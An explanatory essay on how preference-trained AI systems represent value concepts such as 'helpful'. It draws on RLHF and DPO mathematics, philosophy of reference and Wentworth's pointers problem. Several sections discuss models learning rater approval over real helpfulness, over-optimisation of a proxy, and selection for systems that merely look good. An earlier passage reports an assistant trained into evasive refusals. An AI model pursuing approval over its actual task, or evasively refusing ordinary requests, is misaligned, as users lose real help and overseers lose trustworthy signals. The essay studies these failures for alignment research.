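# How learned systems represent human value concepts, and whether an approximate concept counts as the intended target

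## How systems are trained on human preferences

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, although nobody has a formula for helpfulness. A developer who collects enough of these choices can train one neural network to predict them and a second to write answers that the first scores highly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe this as the typical process for aligning a large language model with human values.

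A network that predicts which outputs people prefer has to sort outputs into better and worse somehow. People do similar sorting when they judge an action fair or harmful. A value concept is whatever does this sorting, in a person or a machine. The intended target is what the designers want the system to pursue. They usually cannot measure it, so they train the system on a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the target. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a system trained this way ends up with the concept its designers had in mind, or with something close enough to count.

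Training on human preferences is useful because raters often approve of the helpful answers that designers want, but the training signal measures only the approval. For example, when someone asks an assistant why their program crashes, one answer might fix the bug in two lines, while another gives a page of confident, well-organised explanation that misses it. A rater who does not run the code may well prefer the longer answer.

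### From a base model to a reward model

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next word or word-piece in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should contain information about it but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a base model may hold a great deal of information about what people find helpful without having any particular tendency to be helpful.

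OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT. They first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to train the base model further. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine answers give 36), and the records of which answer in each pair a person judged better are called preference data.

Developers build the reward model by replacing the last layer of the base model. The original layer turns the network's internal activity into next-word predictions, and the new one outputs a single number, the score r. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the base model learned about helpfulness from its text, and training on the preference data adjusts that.

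A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the page of explanation scores 2 and the two-line fix scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the page about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose the page and about 1.31 if the rater chose the fix. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together. Training repeats this process over all the pairs to find the scores that best predict the raters' choices.

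Nothing in the formula refers to helpfulness. If raters prefer the page, a higher score for it is correct for the purposes of training, and their choices alone don't fully show why they made them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and tested how well reward models predicted their choices. The models were right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models matched a rater's choice about as often as another rater would have. That is a respectable result for predicting approval, but it does not directly show whether the approved answers helped anyone.

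### From a reward model to a policy

The policy is the system that actually writes the answers. Developers train it to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this step. It is usually the base model after the extra training on sample answers, though descriptions of the method often just call it the base model. The divergence (in full, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

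Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If developers optimise the score too far, the answers can get worse by the standard the developers cared about, which researchers call over-optimisation.

This objective has an exact solution:

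policy probability = reference probability × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. Return to the crashing program, and suppose that only two answers are possible, with the reference model writing the page 10% of the time and the fix 90% of the time. The scores are still 2 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy writes the page 23% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 45% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. The same reward model, with the same modest preference for the page, can leave the assistant mostly useful or almost never useful, depending on one setting. The formula also shows that this kind of training reweights what the reference model could already produce: an answer with zero probability beforehand keeps zero probability however high its score.

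Nobody computes the solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, in which the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights towards higher scores. The trained policy only approximates the formula. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model, 85% of the time. Approval was both the training signal and the main test, but the researchers also ran checks closer to the target. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so training improved more than raters' approval.

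Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It reads the solution backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must equal

r = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The prediction of the rater's choice then depends only on the policy and the reference model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference data. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did as well as the two-stage version or better. It leaves no separate scoring network for researchers to examine for a value concept, because whatever the system has learned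 about approval is in the same weights that write the answers.

### Learning from behaviour and from written principles

Choices between pairs are only one source of evidence about what people want. Value learning is the general name for methods that infer it from choices, words or conduct. One such method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain people's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. For the coding assistant, the evidence might be which suggestions programmers kept in their programs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem inherently ill-posed, since several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a programmer may keep a suggestion because it works, or because it looks finished and a deadline is close. A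 common remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people take a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and then looks for the reward that makes the observed behaviour most likely. When there are only two courses of action, this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

Another approach replaces many of the human raters with written principles. Anthropic had found that its earlier assistant often dodged difficult questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, even though those replies were not helpful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) addressed this with about ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it; the developers then train on the rewritten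 answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these picks train a reward model in the usual way. The developers used AI comparisons only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value for steering AI safely. The proxy in this method is a model's reading of the principles, so the outcome depends on what the model already associates with words like "harmful".

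### What it means for a network to represent something

As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. In the loosest usage, activity represents anything it correlates with. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes this usage from two stricter ones. In the first, activity must carry information in a format that some later stage could use. The retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple readout can recover it only after much further processing. In the second, later stages must actually use the information. Neuroscientists say one area of the monkey brain represents motion partly because interventions there change the animal's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving.

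A correlation between an internal state and a feature is not enough to show that the state steers the system. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance; and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries the same information about the streets whether someone navigates by it or mops up milk with it, but only the person navigating uses that information. The map need not be perfect, since a person can think about Toronto without knowing everything about it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the requirement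 that the internal activity must be able to get the feature wrong. This matters particularly for values, because otherwise it would make no sense to call a network's concept of helpfulness mistaken.

A network represents helpfulness when some pattern in its activity carries information about which answers are helpful and later computation uses the pattern as that information. A pattern can carry information that the network barely uses. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with snapshots saved during training, at six sizes and eight snapshots each. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on internal activity, could read the variable under study almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot of every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, pushing the activity along the direction the probe had found moved the models' answers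 no more than random pushes did. The paper is a single-author preprint on simple question formats and doesn't test value concepts. It also tested only one kind of push at one place in the network, so the models may have used the information by another route, but the result is still a reason not to infer use from a successful readout.

### Three questions about a learned value concept

The question of whether the coding assistant "has learned what helpful means" combines three separate questions: whether the concept is present in the network, whether it guides what the network does, and whose version of the concept is the standard.

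Whether a concept is present in a model depends on what information the model's activity carries. A base model has processed many exchanges in which someone got a working fix and others in which someone got a polished non-answer, and its activity may well differ between the two. Preference training could leave that difference intact even if the reward score came to track only approval.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on a simple question, listing several possible answers when one was fairly clear from the context. They suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one does not know. The contractors may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. If so, InstructGPT could have held the information that one answer was correct without being guided by it, because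 a learned association between hedging and reward determined what it wrote. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation inside the network.

No measurement of the network can settle which standard its concept of helpfulness should be judged by. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response and, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. OpenAI's contractors worked from detailed instructions, but they had not written the prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned the preferences of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI researchers and worked on prompts from customers whose waiting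 list had begun with OpenAI employees. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source, and they thought it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences at once. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about what such a network contains and what drives its answers, yet disagree about whether it has learned to be helpful, because one judges it by the contractor's preferences and the other by the user's.

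## When a partial grasp still counts as having the concept

Suppose the coding assistant's reward model scores the polished page above the two-line fix. We could say that the network has the concept of helpfulness and misjudged the page, or that it has a different concept, roughly "what raters approve", and judged the page correctly. Both descriptions fit the scores, but they differ on whether the network made a mistake, and so on whether a system guided by it is pursuing the intended target badly or a different target well.

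Philosophers have argued over the same choice about people and animals since at least the 1970s. Their theories imply different conclusions about the reward model, mostly because they differ on which parts of its history matter.

### Borrowing a concept from other people

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagined a patient who knows a fair amount about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is more natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis than that he had been thinking about some other condition all along.

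Burge then kept the patient the same and changed the people around him. This second patient has the same body, the same pains and the same history of hearing and saying "arthritis", but his doctors and dictionaries use the word for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concluded that the second patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows means arthritis. The two patients are identical on the inside, so the difference in what they believe must come from their communities. The difference doesn't depend on the doctor's correction either, since Burge remarks that the patient could have died as soon as he voiced his fear.

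Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar view of words in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an English speaker and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have believed all the same things about the liquid they called "water". Putnam held that their words still referred to different liquids. He also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" applied only to elms because he relied on people who could. He called this reliance the division of linguistic labour. Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. According to a review of his essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that the two speakers' thoughts differ as well.

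McKinsey questions whether Burge's argument shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on their social surroundings. An opponent could say that the patient had his own concept, which covered both joints and thighs, and that what he told the doctor was true. But the patient gave up his view. If he had been using a private concept, he could have answered that the doctor used the word differently.

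If Burge and Putnam are right, the reward model arguably has the concept of helpfulness. It started as a base model, which learned from text by people who used "helpful" to mean helpful. If some pattern in the network's activity gets its content from their usage, that pattern is about helpfulness, and the high score for the page is an error.

But the comparison with the patient is loose, because the reward model outputs a number and uses no words. It also has nothing obviously like the patient's willingness to accept correction. Developers can retrain it, but retraining would change its scores whether or not those scores had been about helpfulness before. The comparison is closer for Anthropic's constitutional method, where a model has to apply a written word such as "harmful". If that model picks the wrong answer, it seems fair to say it has misapplied the word.

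Deference also works best when it is clear whom to defer to. Doctors can settle what counts as arthritis, and users may be the best judges of whether a fix helped them. But for a word like "fair", people disagree about who the experts are, or whether there are any.

### What a frog's detector detects

Deference can't explain how simpler systems such as frogs represent things, because they don't defer to anyone. A frog's eye contains cells that fire when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog then snaps at it. In a pond, most of these things are flies. *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses philosophers' disagreement about whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". When a frog snaps at a passing pellet, the signal has misrepresented the pellet if it means "fly", but it is accurate if it means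 "small dark moving thing", even though the frog didn't catch a fly.

The simplest theory is that an internal symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's work, points out that some non-cats cause the symbol for cats, and some cats fail to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. A causal theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". If it meant the latter, the symbol would be correctly applied when a blow to the head caused it. Fodor named this difficulty the disjunction problem in 1984.

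The reward model has the same problem. Both working fixes and polished pages that miss the bug cause high scores. If a high score represents whatever reliably causes it, then it represents "helpful or polished", and the network was right to score the polished page highly. Designers cannot use a theory that counts every regular error as a correct judgment to find out when a network has misunderstood them.

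Fodor's own solution, from 1987, compares the causes. If blows to the head set off the symbol only because dogs do, but dogs would still set it off if blows did not, then the symbol means "dog". Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. Applied to the reward model, it favours "what raters approve", because helpfulness affected the training only through the raters' choices. If raters had stopped caring whether fixes worked, approved answers would still have earned high scores and helpful ones would not. If the scores had stopped following approval, they would have stopped following helpfulness too.

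Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan instead defended teleological theories, on which an internal state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets that function from a history of selection or learning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in V1, an area of the brain that processes vision. Evolution selected these neurons because their firing carried information about edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge fails at its function and misrepresents.

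This allows for error, but it does not by itself settle what the frog's signal means. Flies and small dark moving things were mostly the same things in the frog's pond, so evolution favoured frogs whose cells fired at both. Millikan looked at the parts of the animal that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, so on her view the signal means something like "food". Karen Neander, who also tied content to function, looked at what the detector responds to and favoured "small dark moving thing".

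The reward model's training selected for agreement with raters, even when a rater chose a useless page. The case for "what raters approve" is therefore stronger than the parallel case about the frog. A frog that swallows a pellet gets no meal, but a reward model that scores an approved but useless page highly has done what its training rewarded.

Millikan's approach makes it easier to say that the score represents "helpful", depending on who counts as using the score. The first user is the algorithm that trains the policy, which runs equally well on any score. Developers also use it, and they may discard a reward model if the assistants they train with it don't help anyone. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that designers' choices can count as a selection process for AI systems, at least to the degree that they do for other artefacts. If so, a company that runs the assistant's fixes to see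 whether they work has a stronger case that its reward model represents helpfulness than a company that only asks whether raters like them.

David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things rather than arbitrary combinations. For example, being gold is a more natural property than being either gold or a Tuesday. Lewis thought that when people's use of a word fits two candidate properties about equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. Philosophers call the more natural candidate a reference magnet.

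"Helpful" looks like a more natural concept than "what these contractors would choose, with these instructions and this much time". If both fit the network's scores about equally well, Lewis's view favours "helpful". But the second probably fits better, since the training data recorded the contractors' choices. Helpfulness is also far from the properties of physics that are the clearest examples of naturalness. Whether networks tend to learn natural concepts is partly an empirical question. The answer matters for the pointers problem, which is how to direct a system at a concept inside a learned model.

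Philosophers have not agreed on which theory is right. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress. The verdicts on the reward model are tentative because they depend on these disputed theories. Still, theories based on the selecting process seem to support "what raters approve", while the case for "helpful" seems strongest when a theory also counts the language and people around the network.

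### Moral words and Moral Twin Earth

So far we have treated "helpful" much like "water" or "elm", but some philosophers think that moral words don't work this way. They mainly dispute Richard Boyd's proposal that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, much as H₂O regulates the use of "water".

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, summarise Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment from their earlier papers. In it, people's use of "right" on Earth responds to a property that a consequentialist theory describes, based on how well actions turn out, while on Moral Twin Earth it responds to a property that a deontological theory describes, based on duties. People otherwise use the word for the same purposes in both places. If Boyd's theory is correct, "right" refers to a different property in each place,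 so a visitor from Earth who said that it was right to break a promise to prevent a disaster would not be contradicting a local who said it was wrong.

Horgan and Timmons think the causal theory of moral words clearly gives the wrong result. In their 1996 version, humans meet Martians who have different moral standards. As the two groups learn each other's languages and begin to trade, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about what to do. Earth chemists, by contrast, have nothing left to argue about once they learn that the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth is XYZ. Horgan and Timmons call the causal theory chauvinistic because it builds one group's standards into the meaning of moral words.

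They also give the example of Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who disagreed deeply about whether governments may spend money on welfare. More reflection seemed unlikely to bring the two men to agree, but it would be strange to conclude that they meant different things by "wrong" and had no real disagreement.

Suppose a company trains two reward models. One learns from raters who think an assistant should refuse any request that might cause harm, and the other from raters who think adults should get the information they ask for. If the content of each network's concept comes only from the choices that shaped it, each model's judgments may be correct about its own version of "harmful". If the Moral Twin Earth intuition applies, the two sets of judgments are rival views of one subject, and at least one is mistaken. Only the second description allows designers to say that a whole group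 of raters got something wrong.

The intuition that humans and Martians disagree may not carry over to networks. Humans and Martians seem to disagree partly because they argue with each other and have to decide how to live together. Two reward models do neither, although their scores shape how two assistants behave. The intuition is also weaker for "helpful" when the matter is mostly factual, such as whether a program still crashes.

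Defenders of causal theories have several replies. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never open to the objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. By Boyd's definition, which Horgan and Timmons quote, a word refers to a property only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property, so it isn't enough for the property to trigger use of the word.

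Under a constraint like Boyd's, whether a reward model's scores are about helpfulness depends on how the developer corrects the model over time. Anthropic, for example, changed its method after its raters rewarded evasive replies. If a developer keeps making corrections like this, the scores may become more accurate about helpfulness, which supports saying that they are about helpfulness. A developer who trains a reward model once and checks it only against more choices from the same raters has no such process for improving the scores.

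Other philosophers accept that "wrong" refers to the same thing on both planets and try to explain why. One explanation uses Lewis's magnets. If moral wrongness is a sufficiently natural property, both communities' words may refer to it despite their different standards. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) derives the shared reference from assumptions about what people really ought to do and from radical interpretation, on which a person's concepts mean whatever makes the best sense of that person. On this account, a community can be badly mistaken about what is wrong and still be thinking about wrongness. But anyone applying the account to a reward model would first have to decide whether its behaviour calls for this kind of interpretation.

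### Whether language models' words refer

The policy does use words like "helpful" and "harmful", so Burge's and Putnam's arguments apply to it more directly, provided its words refer to anything.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it after reading one short, mistaken article. Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false. Luke has still made a claim about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this difference comes from Luke's belonging to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano, and cannot come from what he knows.

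A common argument against the view that language models' words refer is that the models receive only strings of symbols, which alone don't determine what the symbols refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have a history, which connects them to the world whether or not the model has any access to it. They then ask whether a language model belongs to the linguistic community. They do not claim to settle this, but they think a model's ordinary-looking use of language is some evidence that it does. They also accept that, because a model's training text comes from many communities, the reference of its words could be somewhat indeterminate. This matters more for "fair" or "harmful" than for "Peano", since groups may apply the same moral word by quite different standards.

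The main objection Mandelkern and Linzen consider is that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. They reject the demanding version, which requires the speaker to have an accurate description of the thing in mind, because Luke doesn't have one. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to follow the community's usage, which a young child might have. They leave open whether language models have this intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so showing that reference needs little knowledge does not show that it needs no intention. This seems right, and intention is the condition that the reward model most clearly fails to meet.

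In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the more radical position that what an expression is about depends entirely on external relations, and that it is a mistake to look for this in a network's internal computation. On that view, researchers could know exactly how a network calculates a score and still not know what the score is about. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Cappelen and Dever defend the view that AI systems can refer, but think the standard theories of reference are too closely modelled on humans.

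Coelho Mollo and Millière defend reference for some models with a different argument, which depends on the kind of training described in section 1. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is a representation's connection to the world rather than to other representations. Similar structure isn't enough to establish this connection. GPT-3 could work out the colour codes for colour words that were missing from the examples in its prompt, which suggests that its representations of colour words match the layout of colour space. But such matches are too easy to find for a match alone to determine what something represents.

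Coelho Mollo and Millière think two further things are needed. The first is a causal connection. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and language models are connected to it in the same way, through the people who wrote their training text. The second is a function that involves the world. A base model's immediate function is to predict the next piece of text, which it can succeed or fail at whatever the world is like. They argue that training on human feedback adds a function of the right kind. Raters follow norms such as truthfulness, so training rewards answers for matching the facts, and a false answer then counts as a failure and a misrepresentation.

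The weak point is that the facts affect training only through the raters' judgments. If a rater believes a false answer, training rewards it just as it would a true one. "Produce what raters judge to be true" therefore explains all of the rewards, while "produce what is true" explains only most of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a function does not require accuracy. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. But predators did kill the animals that failed to react, whereas a false answer that fools the rater need not bring any comparable penalty in training. Their argument therefore gets weaker as raters become less able to tell a confident mistake from a correct answer.

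Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether any model understands language, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes error possible. If the policy's word "harmful" refers to harm, then calling a dangerous request harmless is false. If the word refers to nothing, the output may mislead a reader but is not itself a false claim about harm.

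### Meaning the right thing and being wrong about it

Settling what a concept refers to would not tell designers whether to build a system that acts on it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes this point using the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. A visitor who knows both what is right and what is "right" in the local sense still has to decide which to consult when choosing what to do, and a theory of reference doesn't settle which. Designers who learned that one network represents the users' version of "helpful" and another the contractors' version would likewise still have to choose between them.

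A system can have the right concept and still be unreliable. The theories that most easily allow a network to have the concept of helpfulness do so because they require so little accuracy. Luke refers to Peano although the one thing he believes about him is false. Burge's patient shares his doctor's concept of arthritis but would be bad at diagnosing it. A reward model might likewise represent helpfulness and still give the polished page a higher score. A policy trained hard to get high scores would then write that page almost every time, whichever theory of meaning is correct. How much error designers can accept depends on what they use the score for.

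## Whether learned models contain human value concepts that can be pointed to

A theory of reference might tell designers what a concept is about, but they also need to find the right concept inside a trained model and make the system act on it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described why this is hard in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He also thought that ordinary training might succeed anyway, because a network might form a concept of what people value on its own if that concept is useful for prediction.

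### Valuing things that another model may lack

Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds based on pictures. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a little-known country. Unless the system already knows that the genocide matters, the pictures probably won't show it. The person then ranks this world about level with a similar one without the genocide, though they would much prefer the second. A few pictures from other worlds may include mass graves, most likely from news broadcasts, and the person will rank those worlds low. But the system may learn only that people don't like to see mass graves in the news.

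It seems obvious that the system should aim at the things people value, not at their estimates of those things. Wentworth agrees, but points out that this is hard to make sense of in general. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a system that serves this person should do.

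To make the difficulty precise, he imagines an idealised person who uses a model of the world to pick the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the model are latent, so the person has to infer them, as they infer trees, cars and other people's moods from what they see and hear. Their utility depends on the latent variables themselves, but their choices depend only on their estimates of them. Even perfectly rational choices therefore reveal only part of what the person values. For example, they may care about the happiness of a stranger they can never affect, and no record of their behaviour would show this.

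Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to predict what each action leads to. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, much as genetic engineering might not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

A system that relies on the person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but a better model of its own may contain nothing that matches the variables the person cares about. Wentworth doesn't think this mismatch always occurs. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict others, so even an alien would have some reason to notice them. The difficulty of the problem depends on how many of the things people value are like trees and how many are like ghosts, which a better model may not contain.

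### From molecules to trees to values

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether a system trained only to predict would learn human values. He started with an extreme case, a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict anything they would say or choose, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about their values. But someone who wanted a machine to pursue those values would still need a rule, which Wentworth calls the embedding, for reading them off the positions of molecules. He concluded that pointing to values is harder than building a model that contains them.

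A molecule-level simulation of a forest contains all the trees, but no part of it represents the concept "tree". Neural networks trained on ordinary data often do have such a part, such as a single neuron or a direction in the network's activity, which responds when a tree is present. This happens in networks with different designs and training data, so Wentworth looked for an explanation in the concept itself.

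His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that helps predict other things far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in a leaf has almost no predictable effect on anything across the valley, because random air movements obscure it, but the tree's species and size have lasting effects. A network can't pass around data on every molecule, so it does better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest. The simulation has no such limit, so it doesn't need a concept of trees.

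One reason to doubt that human values are a natural abstraction is that evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that a tree's biology is also a jumble, but the concept "tree" still summarises what trees have in common. He expects "human" to work the same way, with people's values as one component of the summary, roughly as branching patterns are a component of "tree". His personal estimate was a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his uncertainty was about whether properties of a natural abstraction, such as a person's values, behave like the abstraction itself.

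In a later online comment, he said that the 70% had covered the things people care about, and that he would now give at least 85% for those. He was less sure that "human values" are a natural abstraction in their own right, mainly because values differ so much between distant cultures. This is a significant retreat, because in the 2020 post he had given the figure for values themselves. Two cultures may share the concepts of a promise and a disaster but disagree about whether to break a promise to prevent a disaster, so a network that had learned both concepts would still not have learned which culture's judgment to follow.

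### How preference training might pick up the concept

Even if a network contains a concept of what people value, something has to make the system act on it. Wentworth suggested that training on human feedback could do this by accident. Any data about what people want is a proxy, so a system that fits the data perfectly will learn the process that produced the data, including its mistakes. But if the data are too noisy to reveal the details of that process, and the system starts from a network that already has a simple concept of human values, using that concept may be the easiest way to score well. In his words, the system would use a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

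The scenario closely resembles how developers now train assistants, who start with a base model and then train it on preference data. It works only if the data is good enough to favour the value concept over unrelated rules, but too poor for the system to learn how the raters decide. Wentworth said there might be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

Whether training favors a detailed model of the raters over a concept of what works depends on the kind of mistakes raters make as well as how many. Suppose raters see many pairs of coding answers, one that works and one that doesn't, and choose the working answer 90% of the time. If their mistakes follow no pattern, the best a network can do is always predict a 90% chance that they choose the working answer. Under the logarithmic rule used to train reward models, the average penalty is then about 0.33. A network can reach this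 using a concept of what works, and a detailed model of the raters would do no better. But if raters choose wrongly exactly when the broken answer is longer and more polished, a network that learns this habit can bring the penalty close to zero, and training will push it to do so.

Real preference data seem to contain both kinds of mistake. Some of the disagreement among OpenAI's contractors may have been random, but Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred evasive replies consistently enough for a model to learn that preference. More data also makes weaker patterns easier to learn, so models could learn subtler mistakes as developers collect more.

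Wentworth thought that developers might find the window through trial and error, by training on various signals and keeping the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. His main worry was that this selects for systems that look good. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers will keep a system whose failures they don't notice. He gave the scenario a 10 to 20% chance of producing an aligned system, assuming that the simple embedding exists. Combined with the 70%, this comes to between 7 and 14%. He put the overall chance at about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term, and did not base any of these estimates on experiments.

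He still found the scenario attractive compared with other proposals. A system that pursues a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on a serious error, while a system that tries to look good would probably design successors better at looking good. But he said nobody could tell for sure which kind they had.

### When one model's concepts translate into another's

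The claim that different minds form the same concepts was informal in 2020. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave mathematical conditions under which one model's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. They divide what the two models predict into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets these conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

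Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, learning about one part gives them no further information about the other. Redundancy means that they could work out Λ from either part alone. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two patches in a photograph of a bicycle frame. Each patch shows the paint colour and a few scratches, and the scratches in one patch are unrelated to those in the other. The colour is a natural latent, because either patch reveals it and it is the only thing the patches have in common. "The colour plus the scratches in the first patch" meets the mediation condition but fails redundancy, since the second patch doesn't reveal the first one's scratches.

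Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the patches but use different latent variables. Alice's is the colour, and Bob's is the colour plus the first patch's scratches. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows his can work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for any variable of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first patch or the whole second patch as his variable, because each trivially meets the mediation condition. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each patch, which is what redundancy requires.

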